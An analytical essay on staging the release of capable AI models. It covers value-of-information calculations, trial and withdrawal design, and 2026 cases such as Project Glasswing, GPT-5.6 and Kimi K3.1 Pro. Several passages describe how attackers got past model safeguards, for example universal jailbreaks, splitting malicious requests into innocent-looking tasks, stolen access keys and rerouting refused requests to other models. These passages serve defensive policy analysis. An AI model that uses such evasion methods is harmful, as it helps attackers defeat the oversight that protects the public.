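In the example, q is the pass-through share. General release is worth 10 − 100q a year, limited release is worth 4 − 10q, and withholding is worth 0. The committee assigns a 90% chance to q being 0.03 and a 10% chance to it being 0.8, so the expected value of a year of limited release is 2.93 and that of a year of general release is −0.7.

Suppose a quarter-year of limited release would reveal q perfectly. That quarter is worth 2.93/4, or 0.73. If q turns out to be 0.03, the company opens the capability to everyone for the other three quarters, which is worth 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. If q turns out to be 0.8, it withholds the capability. The expected value over the year is

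0.73 + 0.9 × 5.25 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.46

Staging is therefore worth 2.53 more than staying limited all year. Decision analysts call a gain like this the value of information. All of it comes from the company acting on what it learns. A company that opened access after the first quarter regardless of what it found would get only 0.21.

### What a quiet trial shows

No real trial reveals q perfectly. Let *d* be the chance that the trial exposes the safeguards if they are bad (q = 0.8), and assume for simplicity that good safeguards never cause an alarm. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the safeguards are bad after a quiet trial is

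P(bad | quiet) = 0.1(1 − *d*) / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − *d*)]

With these payoffs, general release is better than limited release only if the chance of bad safeguards is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. In other words, good safeguards must be at least 20 times as likely as bad ones. After a quiet trial, this requires

0.1(1 − *d*) / 0.9 ≤ 1/20

1 − *d* ≤ 0.45

*d* ≥ 0.55

So a quiet trial justifies general release only if bad safeguards would have had at least a 55% chance of being exposed.

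| *d* | Chance of bad safeguards after a quiet trial | Year's value if the company then opens access | Year's value if it stays limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.21 | 2.93 |
| 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.78 | 3.02 |
| 0.55 | 4.8% | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| 0.8 | 2.2% | 4.41 | 3.17 |
| 1 | 0% | 5.46 | 3.23 |

(In both value columns, the company withholds the capability if the trial exposes bad safeguards.)

The 0.55 depends heavily on the committee's initial estimate of the chance that the safeguards were bad. If that estimate had been 5%, a trial with *d* = 0.05 would have been enough, while an estimate of 20% would have required *d* = 0.8.

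A trial with friendly users probably falls far short of any of the higher figures. Suppose each of 50 vetted organizations has a 0.2% chance of containing someone who seriously attacks the safeguards during the quarter. The chance of at least one such attack is about 10%. If the company would notice half of the successful attacks, *d* is at most about 0.05, and three months in which it notices none lower the estimated chance that the safeguards are bad only from 10% to 9.5%.

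The company would learn much more by opening the model to everyone and withdrawing it if the safeguards failed. If three months of general release revealed q, the year would be worth 4.55, compared with about 2.95 for the friendly trial. Expected value therefore seems to favor experimenting on the public, but if the safeguards were bad, those three months would cause 20 units of harm instead of 2, mostly to people who never agreed to the experiment. The 4.55 is also too high if attackers have saved working exploits, because the harm would then continue after the company withdrew the model.

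The company can get around this by hiring attackers. If it keeps access limited but has them attack enough to raise *d* to 0.83, it also gets 4.55, with a tenth of the potential harm during the trial.

### Designing the stages

A plan for the flaw-finding model could look like this.

| Stage | Who gets access | What they get | What the company must see before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 maintainers of important software, and two outside red teams | Maintainers get the full capability, red teams the version meant for the public | 3,000 recorded hours of attack with no universal jailbreak, and patches for most of the serious flaws found |
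| 2 | Security teams that pass vetting, and 1,000 ordinary customers | Security teams get the full capability, customers the public version | Monitoring staff catch at least eight of ten simulated attackers hidden among the customers |
| 3 | Everyone | The public version | Further evidence before any loosening of the safeguards |

The red teams and customers need the public version because a trial can't test safeguards that are switched off. If vetted users get a less restricted model, *d* is zero for the disabled safeguards, however long the trial lasts.

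A company can also release one capability at a time. Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Fable 5 described a planned program for biology researchers that would turn off the model's biology and chemistry safeguards but keep its cybersecurity safeguards on. Someone who stole an account from that program would therefore get little help with cyberattacks.

The conditions in the last column require someone to gather evidence. "No serious incidents" is a poor condition because a company that monitors badly can meet it more easily than one that monitors well. The company can also use simulated attackers to roughly measure how well it notices misuse, provided the monitoring staff don't know which accounts are simulated.

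The best length for a stage depends on how fast it produces evidence. Suppose testing has a 30% chance each month of exposing bad safeguards, and the company decides at the end of the stage. Over a one-year horizon, the best length is about five months, with a value of 4.21. If the chance is only 5% a month, *d* is still 0.46 after a whole year, so the company should never open access based on that trial. A stage also has to last longer than the misuse it is meant to detect. Two weeks may be long enough to detect someone writing an exploit, but not a biological project that takes months.

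Somebody other than the head of the launch should be able to stop the next stage. If nobody makes a decision, access should stay as it is, so that it doesn't widen just because a committee missed a meeting.

Deliberate attacks raise *d* most when the attackers try different things. If each of two red teams has a 40% chance of exposing bad safeguards and their failures are independent, *d* is 0.64. If both would try the same things, it stays at about 0.4. The company can also let friendly users, such as a bank's security staff, who may be good at this, attack the safeguards and pay them for what they find.

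Drug developers also use stages. Phase 1 typically tests a drug's safety and dosage in 20 to 100 people, Phase 2 tests it in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 in several hundred to several thousand. Starting with a small group limits exposure for both drugs and AI capabilities. In 2006, a London trial gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy volunteers within a short time, and all six became critically ill. Experts then recommended treating one volunteer first and waiting. Similarly, a company that admits 50 organizations at once can't learn from the first few before admitting the rest. But vetted users don't resemble attackers in the way that patients in a late-stage trial resemble those who will later take the drug, so admitting more vetted users doesn't solve the problem of measuring how well the safeguards work against attackers.

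### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic offered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, a program meant to give defenders a head start. The model's capabilities had increased so much that Anthropic decided not to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

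| Date in 2026 | Who could use it | Version |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 organizations | Mythos Preview |
| June 2 | About 150 more, after meeting security requirements | Mythos Preview |
| June 9 | Everyone | Fable 5, with safeguards |
| June 9 | Existing partners | Mythos 5, with cybersecurity safeguards lifted |
| June 12 | Nobody | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended |
| July 1 | Everyone | Fable 5 again |
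| November | Organizations that pass vetting | Mythos 5.2 |

During the first stage, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by May 22, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic learned that security was now limited by how fast flaws could be verified, reported to the software's maintainers and patched, rather than by how fast they could be found.

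Giving defenders a head start can justify a stage even if the company learns nothing about its safeguards, because attackers can't use flaws that have already been patched. In the invented example, patches would have to reduce the potential harm by about 38% before general release became better than limited release, given the committee's original beliefs. The length of the stage should therefore depend on how quickly people patch flaws, which a count of 10,000 discoveries doesn't measure.

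The limit on exposure was imperfect. In April, Anthropic investigated reports that a small group had gained access to Mythos through an outside vendor, and found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that vendor, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities*.

The partners' experience provided almost no evidence about Fable 5's safeguards, because they had been using Mythos Preview for the work that Fable 5's new classifiers block. Evidence about the classifiers came from the separate red-teaming and bounty. It was less reassuring than the absence of a universal jailbreak suggests, because AISI had "made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window", as Anthropic disclosed at launch.

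Anthropic's public statements also leave it unclear what evidence allowed the next stage. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, said that general release needed highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed. One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". The statements can be reconciled, because the first called for safeguards that were both strong and precise, while Fable 5's were strong but imprecise and passed most biology and chemistry requests to an older model. But readers have to infer this, because Anthropic hadn't published which test result would allow the next stage.

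Fable 5's overcautious classifiers are a form of staging, because Anthropic planned to narrow them as it learned more. Staging a release this way is easier to reverse than admitting new users, and it lets the company learn from the whole public, including attackers, while still blocking the most dangerous help.

Three days after the release, the government acted on the bypass that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop new releases across the industry. That is probably true if every bypass counts as a failure. A staged release plan has to define which findings would stop the release, and everyone with the power to stop it has to agree on that definition beforehand.

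### GPT-5.6's thirteen days

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the request came from the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Earlier that month, President Trump had ordered agencies to set up a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to models, according to Fortune (2026).

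OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 with around 20 companies on June 26 (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

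The preview limited exposure for 13 days, but the 20 companies with access were known to the government and very unlikely to attack the safeguards. The useful evidence came from AISI and the other testers OpenAI had asked to attack the safeguards, and AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round. OpenAI could have learned as much from those testers without the preview, though the preview may have given it time to fix what they found.

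In the statement that McNeal quotes, OpenAI called the preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". OpenAI gave a rough date for the next stage but didn't name any finding that would postpone it. The government was still building its framework for testing models, so OpenAI probably couldn't know exactly what it had to show. OpenAI also opposed making this process the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including defenders.

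### Releases that cannot be recalled

The best-known early staged release was that of GPT-2, a text generator. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only a small version, fearing that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI staged the release by size because once it published a version's weights, it couldn't take them back. Its experience up to November was weak evidence about the full model, since people inclined to misuse it had only had weaker versions. Two graduate students had also published their own copy of the full model in August, so by November withholding the original gave very little protection.

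A developer that plans to publish weights can begin with a hosted stage. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps on October 23, 2026, and promised the weights by November 4, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Hosted access can show outsiders how capable a model is, but it shows much less about safeguards, because classifiers and account bans run on the developer's computers and don't come with the downloaded files. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, also reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests.

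In the example, a general release is worth 4.55 units if the company can withdraw it after a quarter, once it knows q, and −0.7 if the company can never withdraw it. The ability to withdraw is therefore worth 5.25 units. An open-weight developer cannot withdraw a release, so it needs to gather beforehand the evidence that a hosted developer can collect afterwards.

The main safeguard left is what the model has and hasn't learned. Moonshot had reason to rely on this. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that government testers found that the refusals of Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced the growth in its models' hacking ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and gets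 rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

It then compared the result with a version trained without the removal, on an in-house test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

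The figures in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) show that removing hacking skills had a real but small effect. The new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

Removal may work better in biology, where dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from the rest. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of a small model's training data. The model then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to put the knowledge back. But it could still use such information if it was in the prompt, so a user with the right documents could get around the filter.

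Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). It argued that the model remained behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. This is the wrong comparison for misuse. Proprietary models are more capable, but their developers block most users from the dangerous capabilities and can ban accounts, so an attacker may get more help from a weaker model with no restrictions. A better argument for release is that attackers could already download a DeepSeek model that scored slightly higher on the same test. But that argument is about marginal risk, and small increases in risk from many releases can add up.

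Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, especially those with old code that nobody reviews. That benefit is real, and a hosted model may not reach all of them. Still, The Decoder quotes AISI's warning that open models, as they get better at hacking, pose "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Twelve days between hosted access and the release of the weights is very little time to find out how large that risk is. The most informative test would let red teams retrain the model as an attacker would, before anyone can download it.

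### Who gets access first

Trusted access gives a head start to organizations that are already powerful. Glasswing's launch partners included some of the world's largest companies. The security companies among them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, compete with smaller firms that had no access. Mythos Preview was also expensive, though Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organizations.

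Starting with large organizations makes sense. Anthropic estimated that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Fixing one widely used program also protects everyone who runs it, including small businesses outside Glasswing. But it doesn't secure software that only one small hospital uses, or fix that hospital's badly configured network. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 organizations in the program in June were at most 0.1% of that number.

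Governments have a stronger position than other users because they can be customers and also decide who else gets access. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that OpenAI vetted government applicants to its April cybersecurity program the same way it vetted companies. Two months later, the US government was approving GPT-5.6's customers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that when the export controls on Mythos 5 ended, Anthropic restored access for a set of US organizations with the government's approval. Defenders in other countries could reasonably conclude that their access depends on American politics.

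Some of this unfairness is avoidable. A developer can publish its entry criteria, answer applications by a deadline, explain refusals, and reserve places for nonprofits and security firms that serve small clients. By November, Anthropic had opened one application process for security teams and another for life scientists, which is fairer than choosing partners privately. The rest of the unfairness is hard to remove, because every vetting process favors applicants with lawyers, references and a public record. That seems acceptable for a capability like help with pathogens, which few people legitimately need, but it is a serious argument for keeping the limited stage short when the capability is finding software flaws, because almost every organization has something to defend.

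### Whether limited access ever stays limited

Critics can also complain that a "limited" stage is only a launch schedule. OpenAI moved from limited to full release within nine months for GPT-2 and within two weeks for GPT-5.6. Moonshot announced the deadline for releasing Kimi's weights on the day hosted access began. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised Mythos-class models to all customers within weeks. Anthropic wrote on the same day that strong enough safeguards didn't exist yet. A limited stage is also good publicity. *Behold Mythos!* considers splitting the release into two versions reasonable, but notes that some observers see Anthropic's emphasis on safety as a way to persuade the market that the company has the most powerful technology.

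A developer that widened access after every stage may still have acted in good faith. If each release independently has a 90% chance of having good safeguards, there is a 59% chance that five in a row will all merit wider access. Some limits have also lasted. Seven months after Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic still gave the version with fewer safeguards only to vetted organizations, and in November it postponed another release because its classifiers weren't ready.

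The complaint is much stronger against a company that announces a date without a condition. Customers, investors and staff then plan around the date, and the burden of proof shifts to any committee that wants to delay, which has to justify the delay to all of them. A company can avoid this by announcing the test that has to be passed and leaving the date open. When it widens access, it can publish the result, along with its estimate of how likely the trial was to expose bad safeguards.

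## Using incident data and deciding when to withdraw

Once anyone can use a model, real attackers test its safeguards, which gives the developer evidence that a trial with friendly users cannot. But the developer will miss some attacks, and it rarely learns what an attacker did with the model's answers.

| Signal | What the developer learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempts | How often the classifiers stop something | Requests that got through, and whether blocked users found help elsewhere |
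| Banned accounts | How often staff found a violation | How many people were behind the accounts, and whether they came back |
| Reported jailbreaks | That somebody could break the safeguards | Jailbreaks that people keep to themselves |
| Confirmed misuse | What an attacker asked this model to do | What the attacker did with other tools |
| Harm | That an attack took place | Whether the attacker used an AI model, and whose |

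Changes in these counts are hard to interpret. If bans double, there may be twice as many attackers, or the developer may have hired more investigators. The number of blocked attempts can fall because attackers gave up or because they found a way past the safeguards. A developer can reduce this problem by running one unchanged detector on each month's traffic, alongside its newer ones.

### How cases get lost

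According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company learns of suspicious activity from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners or public sources. Investigators work out what the person was doing and, if the evidence allows, who they are. The company then bans the accounts and uses the findings to strengthen its safeguards.

Cases can drop out at every step. In a hypothetical year with 100 serious misuse projects, 20 run through channels where the developer keeps no records, and the detectors flag half of the other 80. Staff have time to investigate 20 of those 40 and find enough evidence to confirm 15. The company then knows of 15% of the projects, and the public knows of only the 3% that the company publishes.

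Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, gives examples of these gaps. One platform gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude through a service that stored no conversations. Criminals used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks, so their traffic came from a legitimate customer's account. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group, but the safeguards were less consistent when the group split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks.

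Attackers also spread their work across companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they seldom use only one platform and sometimes use several AI models. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in a Russian influence operation OpenAI disclosed in October, the company mostly saw the operators writing reports to a superior and in most cases did not see them create campaign material.

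Harm also goes unreported in medicine, even though doctors have no reason to hide from regulators. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of side-effect reporting and found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI misuse.

### Why a quiet year is weak evidence

In the three-option example, the flaw-finding model causes 100 units of harm a year without safeguards. Suppose this harm comes from a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that costs 10,000 units. The yearly chance is then 0.8% if the safeguards are bad (q = 0.8) and 0.03% if they are good (q = 0.03). A committee that starts with a 10% belief that they are bad would update as follows after a year of general release without a catastrophe:

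P(bad | quiet year) = (0.1 × 0.992) / (0.1 × 0.992 + 0.9 × 0.9997) = 9.9%

The committee has learned almost nothing. It would need about 103 years without a catastrophe to lower its belief to 4.8%, the level at which general release becomes better than limited release. A single catastrophe would raise the belief to 75%, but too late to prevent the harm from that catastrophe.

The Space Shuttle flew safely 24 times before Challenger broke apart in 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Even if the chance was 1 in 100, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row was 79%.

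Developers can also count smaller incidents, such as confirmed cases in which the model helped someone break into a network. If a developer would detect every such case and sees none in 12 months, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the incident rate at 3/12, or 0.25 a month. If it would detect only one case in five, the bound rises to 0.25/0.2, or 1.25 a month, so there could be as many as 15 incidents a year even though the developer saw none. At the 6% reporting rate from the drug studies, the bound would be about 4 a month.

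The detection rate is uncertain. Suppose staff catch 4 of 20 simulated attackers. The best estimate is 20%, but the 95% range runs from about 6% to 44%, so the bound could be anywhere from 0.6 to 4.4 incidents a month. Real attackers may also be harder to catch than simulated ones. A company that wants reassurance from a clean record should therefore spend money on measuring its detection rate, because another month without a detected incident would add little information.

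### Learning from precursors

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, a similar sequence melted about half of the reactor core at Three Mile Island.

The Davis-Besse event was a precursor, an observed event that comes before harm and is more frequent than harm. In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started a program to study such events. Its analysts take a real event, enter whatever failed into a model of the plant, and calculate the chance that the remaining equipment and operators would have failed too. The commission counts an event as a precursor if that chance of core damage was at least one in a million, and as a significant one if it was at least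 one in a thousand. If *n* precursors occur in *T* years of operation, the accident rate is roughly

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *T*

where each *p* is the chance that the event would have become an accident.

Suppose a developer applies the formula to a year in which it recorded 30 universal jailbreaks reported by friendly researchers, four that suspicious users were already using, and one attack project that was nearly complete. Experts put the chance that each incident would have led to a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 for the reported jailbreaks, 1 in 2,000 for those already in use, and 1 in 100 for the attack project. The total is 0.0003 + 0.002 + 0.01, or about 1.2% a year.

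Four-fifths of that estimate comes from one case. If the experts had rated that case at 1 in 1,000, the total would have been 0.33%. Nuclear analysts can base such numbers on plant diagrams and equipment records, but they still disagree. When Joseph Minarick and Carl Kukielka applied the method to American reactors in 1982, they estimated an accident rate dozens of times higher than the one in a major 1975 government study, and the industry disputed their estimate.

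The developer must also avoid counting a jailbreak and the project that used it as two separate risks. It must then make assumptions about how many precursors it missed and how similar they are to the ones it detected. If it detects one in five and the missed ones are similar, the 1.2% becomes about 6%. But the missed cases probably involve more skilled people, so 6% could still be too low. Unlike valves, attackers also learn from a near miss.

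Precursors are more useful for judging whether safeguards are good or bad. Suppose there would be six serious precursors a year with bad safeguards and one with good safeguards. The committee again starts at 10%.

| What the developer sees in one year | Chance that the safeguards are bad |
|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 9.9% |
| No precursors, if it detects one in five | 3.9% |
| No precursors, if it detects all of them | 0.07% |
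| One precursor, if it detects one in five | 20% |

In this example, a year without precursors justifies general release even if detection is poor. The result depends on the assumed rates of six and one, which the developer has to estimate from red-team results and earlier models.

A developer can also look for precursors. In the safety case that Clymer and colleagues describe, a hypothetical developer's red team keeps searching social media and black markets for new jailbreaks after release. The developer buys jailbreaks when their price falls below what a novice attacker might pay. A sudden fall in price also suggests that the safeguards have become easier to break.

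### Checking the data repeatedly

A developer will check its incident counts every week or month, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated in 1969 that a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when used once has a 19% chance of at least one when used ten times as the data accumulate.

Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) describes a test that avoids this problem. After each observation, the user calculates how many times as likely the data are under one hypothesis as under the other, and stops when this ratio crosses an upper or lower limit, both of which are set to allow for repeated checks.

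With the rates of six and one precursor a year, and full detection, the ratio after *k* precursors in *t* years is

6^*k* × e^(−5*t*)

Suppose the developer accepts a 5% chance of withdrawing a model whose safeguards are good and a 10% chance of clearing one whose safeguards are bad. Wald's upper limit is then about 0.9/0.05, or 18, and the lower limit is about 0.1/0.95, or 0.105.

| Precursors seen | Withdraw if they all arrive within | Clear the safeguards if no more arrive by |
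|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not applicable | 5.4 months |
| 1 | Never on one alone | 9.7 months |
| 2 | 1.7 months | 14 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 18 months |

A decision that the safeguards are adequate can't be permanent, because someone may find a universal jailbreak a year later. To keep checking, the developer can use a method that the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. The developer keeps a running total of the evidence for a problem but never lets it fall below zero, so a long quiet period can't cancel out a later burst of incidents.

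Health agencies monitor vaccines in a similar way. Martin Kulldorff and colleagues adapted Wald's test for the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US system that checks health records for side effects as people receive a new vaccine. Their version doesn't require a guess about how much the vaccine raises the risk. By early 2008 the system had linked a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox to extra fever-related seizures. Later analysis found about one extra seizure per 2,300 doses compared with separate injections, and US advisers withdrew their preference for the combined vaccine.

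The vaccine system records how many people received a dose, and hospitals record seizures whether or not anyone suspects the vaccine. An AI company, by contrast, usually doesn't know how many people tried to misuse its model, and it records only the misuse it suspects. If its detectors improve halfway through the year, the test may signal a problem even though misuse hasn't increased. The company would have to correct the expected rates each time it changes its monitoring.

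### What developers have found after release

The companies' threat reports contain few numbers that such a test could use. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and 67.3% of them had used AI to make offensive tools. These figures cover only people Anthropic caught and don't show how many others there were. Anthropic also says that its September report covers the most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse. OpenAI tends to report clusters of accounts, with two in its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* in June and two more in October.

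The reports are more informative about how cases are discovered. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The classifier blocked every exchange about the application, but staff kept investigating because the planned work involved a military institute. They found the platform that served researchers in unsupported countries and had dozens of users, many of them virologists. A company that recorded the blocked request as a success and didn't investigate further would not have found the platform.

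OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a similar investigation, which began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a fake index of countries' sovereignty and a much larger operation.

Some evidence comes from outside the developer's own systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on investigations of break-ins as well as on Gemini, Google's model. It reports the first case the group had found in which criminals had probably used AI to develop an exploit for an unknown software flaw. Google doesn't think they used Gemini, so another developer's model may have contributed to a planned mass attack without that developer knowing.

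Developers usually respond to a case of misuse by banning the user and adjusting the safeguards. SecurityBrief US reported that Google disrupted several campaigns by disabling accounts and other assets, and used what it learned to update its models' safety systems. Anthropic added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development after finding misuse by, among others, a group in Yemen that used Claude to write missile guidance software.

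In two cases that had a larger effect on Anthropic's thinking about access, researchers redesigned toxins with Claude's help. The biology classifier let most of the work through, which Anthropic had intended because the same research can produce painkillers. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted access, since a classifier can't reliably determine a user's intent. Incident data should lead to changes like this, although Anthropic could have foreseen the problem without the incidents.

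The September report also says that none of the misuse involved Claude Fable or Mythos models, except for one case in which a rival copied a model's abilities. That is encouraging but weak evidence about Fable 5's safeguards, because the public could use Fable 5 for only about two months of the period. Even if every case were detected, the 95% upper bound on the rate of misuse would be about 1.4 cases a month. If only one case in five were detected, it would be about 7.

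Attackers may also have switched to other models. One researcher planning work on bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers blocked the work on the stronger ones. Anthropic reasonably counts this as a success, since the weaker models gave less help. But when Claude would refuse a request, the chikungunya platform sent it to a competitor's model. Switching like this could lower Anthropic's incident count without reducing the risk to the public.

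### Reporting deadlines

Regulators could combine what several developers see, and three sets of rules now require reports.

| Rule | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours |
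| EU Code of Practice | The developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The California deadlines come from the statute's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack. The starting point for New York's comes from the governor's memo, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In all three cases the deadline runs from when the developer learns something, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report. New York partly addresses this by letting the public report incidents too, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk information.

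California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers actual harm, model theft that leads to injury, and models that escape control. A universal jailbreak that a developer patches before anyone gets hurt would normally not count. Regulators therefore receive few reports of the precursors they would learn the most from. American nuclear plants, by contrast, must report many equipment failures that hurt nobody, and the precursor program depends on those reports.

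Outsiders may soon learn a little more from the first annual report that California's emergency office makes to the legislature on the incidents it has reviewed. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the due date as January 1, 2027.

### Writing a withdrawal rule before release

Reporting an incident doesn't stop it. One criminal group in Anthropic's report went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A developer that starts discussing its options after learning of such an attack will be too late, so it should decide beforehand what will trigger a withdrawal, what the withdrawal will involve, how quickly it will happen and who will carry it out. For the invented flaw-finding model, the rule might look like this.

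| Trigger | Deadline | Action | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credible report of a universal jailbreak that many people could use | 4 hours | Restrict the capability to vetted users until staff have tested the report | Duty officer |
| Two serious precursors within 7 weeks, or three within 6 months | 3 days | Return to the previous stage of release | Head of safeguards |
| Evidence that someone is using the model in an attack that endangers lives | 1 hour | Suspend the attacker's access, and everyone's if the attacker can get back in, and alert the authorities | Duty officer |
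| Monitoring fails, or staff catch fewer than half of the simulated attackers | 7 days | Tighten the classifiers and stop any widening of access | Head of monitoring |

Under the first row, the developer must act before it knows whether the report is true. This makes sense in the three-option example. If the report is true and everyone can use a universal jailbreak, q is 1. A year of general release is then worth −90, compared with −6 for limited release, so restricting access saves 84 units a year. If the report is false and q is 0.03, restricting access loses 3.3 units a year. The developer should therefore restrict access before investigating if it thinks the report has more than a 3.8% chance of being true (3.3/87.3).

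That figure leaves out the disruption to customers who rely on the model. If the loss from a sudden restriction is ten times what the formula gives, the chance has to be above 28%. The developer can limit the disruption by making the restriction narrow and brief. In April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine after six cases of a rare clotting disorder among more than 6.8 million doses. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning.

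A developer can impose a narrow restriction only if it has built the means to do so. Anthropic lacked them in June, when it had to shut Fable 5 off for everyone. A developer should practice turning off one capability, one group of users or one country, and time how long it takes. The one-month response time in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues is a placeholder that each developer should replace with a time it has shown it can meet.

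The rule should also state what must happen before access is restored, and who decides. Otherwise the duty officer may hesitate to restrict access for fear that nobody will be able to restore it.

### The pressure to keep a model available

The drawbacks of withdrawal are immediate and easy to see, because customers complain, revenue falls and competitors gain. But if withdrawal prevents an attack, nobody sees the benefit. OpenAI faced some of this pressure in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. So many users protested that it restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, a decision unrelated to misuse.

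People also get used to warnings. Before the Challenger disaster, hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on several flights. On one flight, the gas eroded a seal to a third of the depth at which it had failed in tests, and managers called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later named this gradual acceptance of warning signs the normalization of deviance.

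An AI company could easily make the same mistake. If the first ten jailbreaks cause no visible harm, staff may treat the eleventh as routine, even though the first ten are evidence that the safeguards are weak. A written rule helps because someone then has to defend a decision not to act. The person responsible should be able to act without asking the head of the product. The company could still override the rule, but whoever does so should have to explain why to the board in writing, so that more people know about it.

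Too many false alarms would also undermine the rule, because executives will soon loosen the triggers or stop obeying them if every minor bypass forces a withdrawal. That is a reason to use a test like Wald's for ambiguous evidence and to reserve the immediate responses for events that could do serious damage within hours.

### What withdrawal cannot undo

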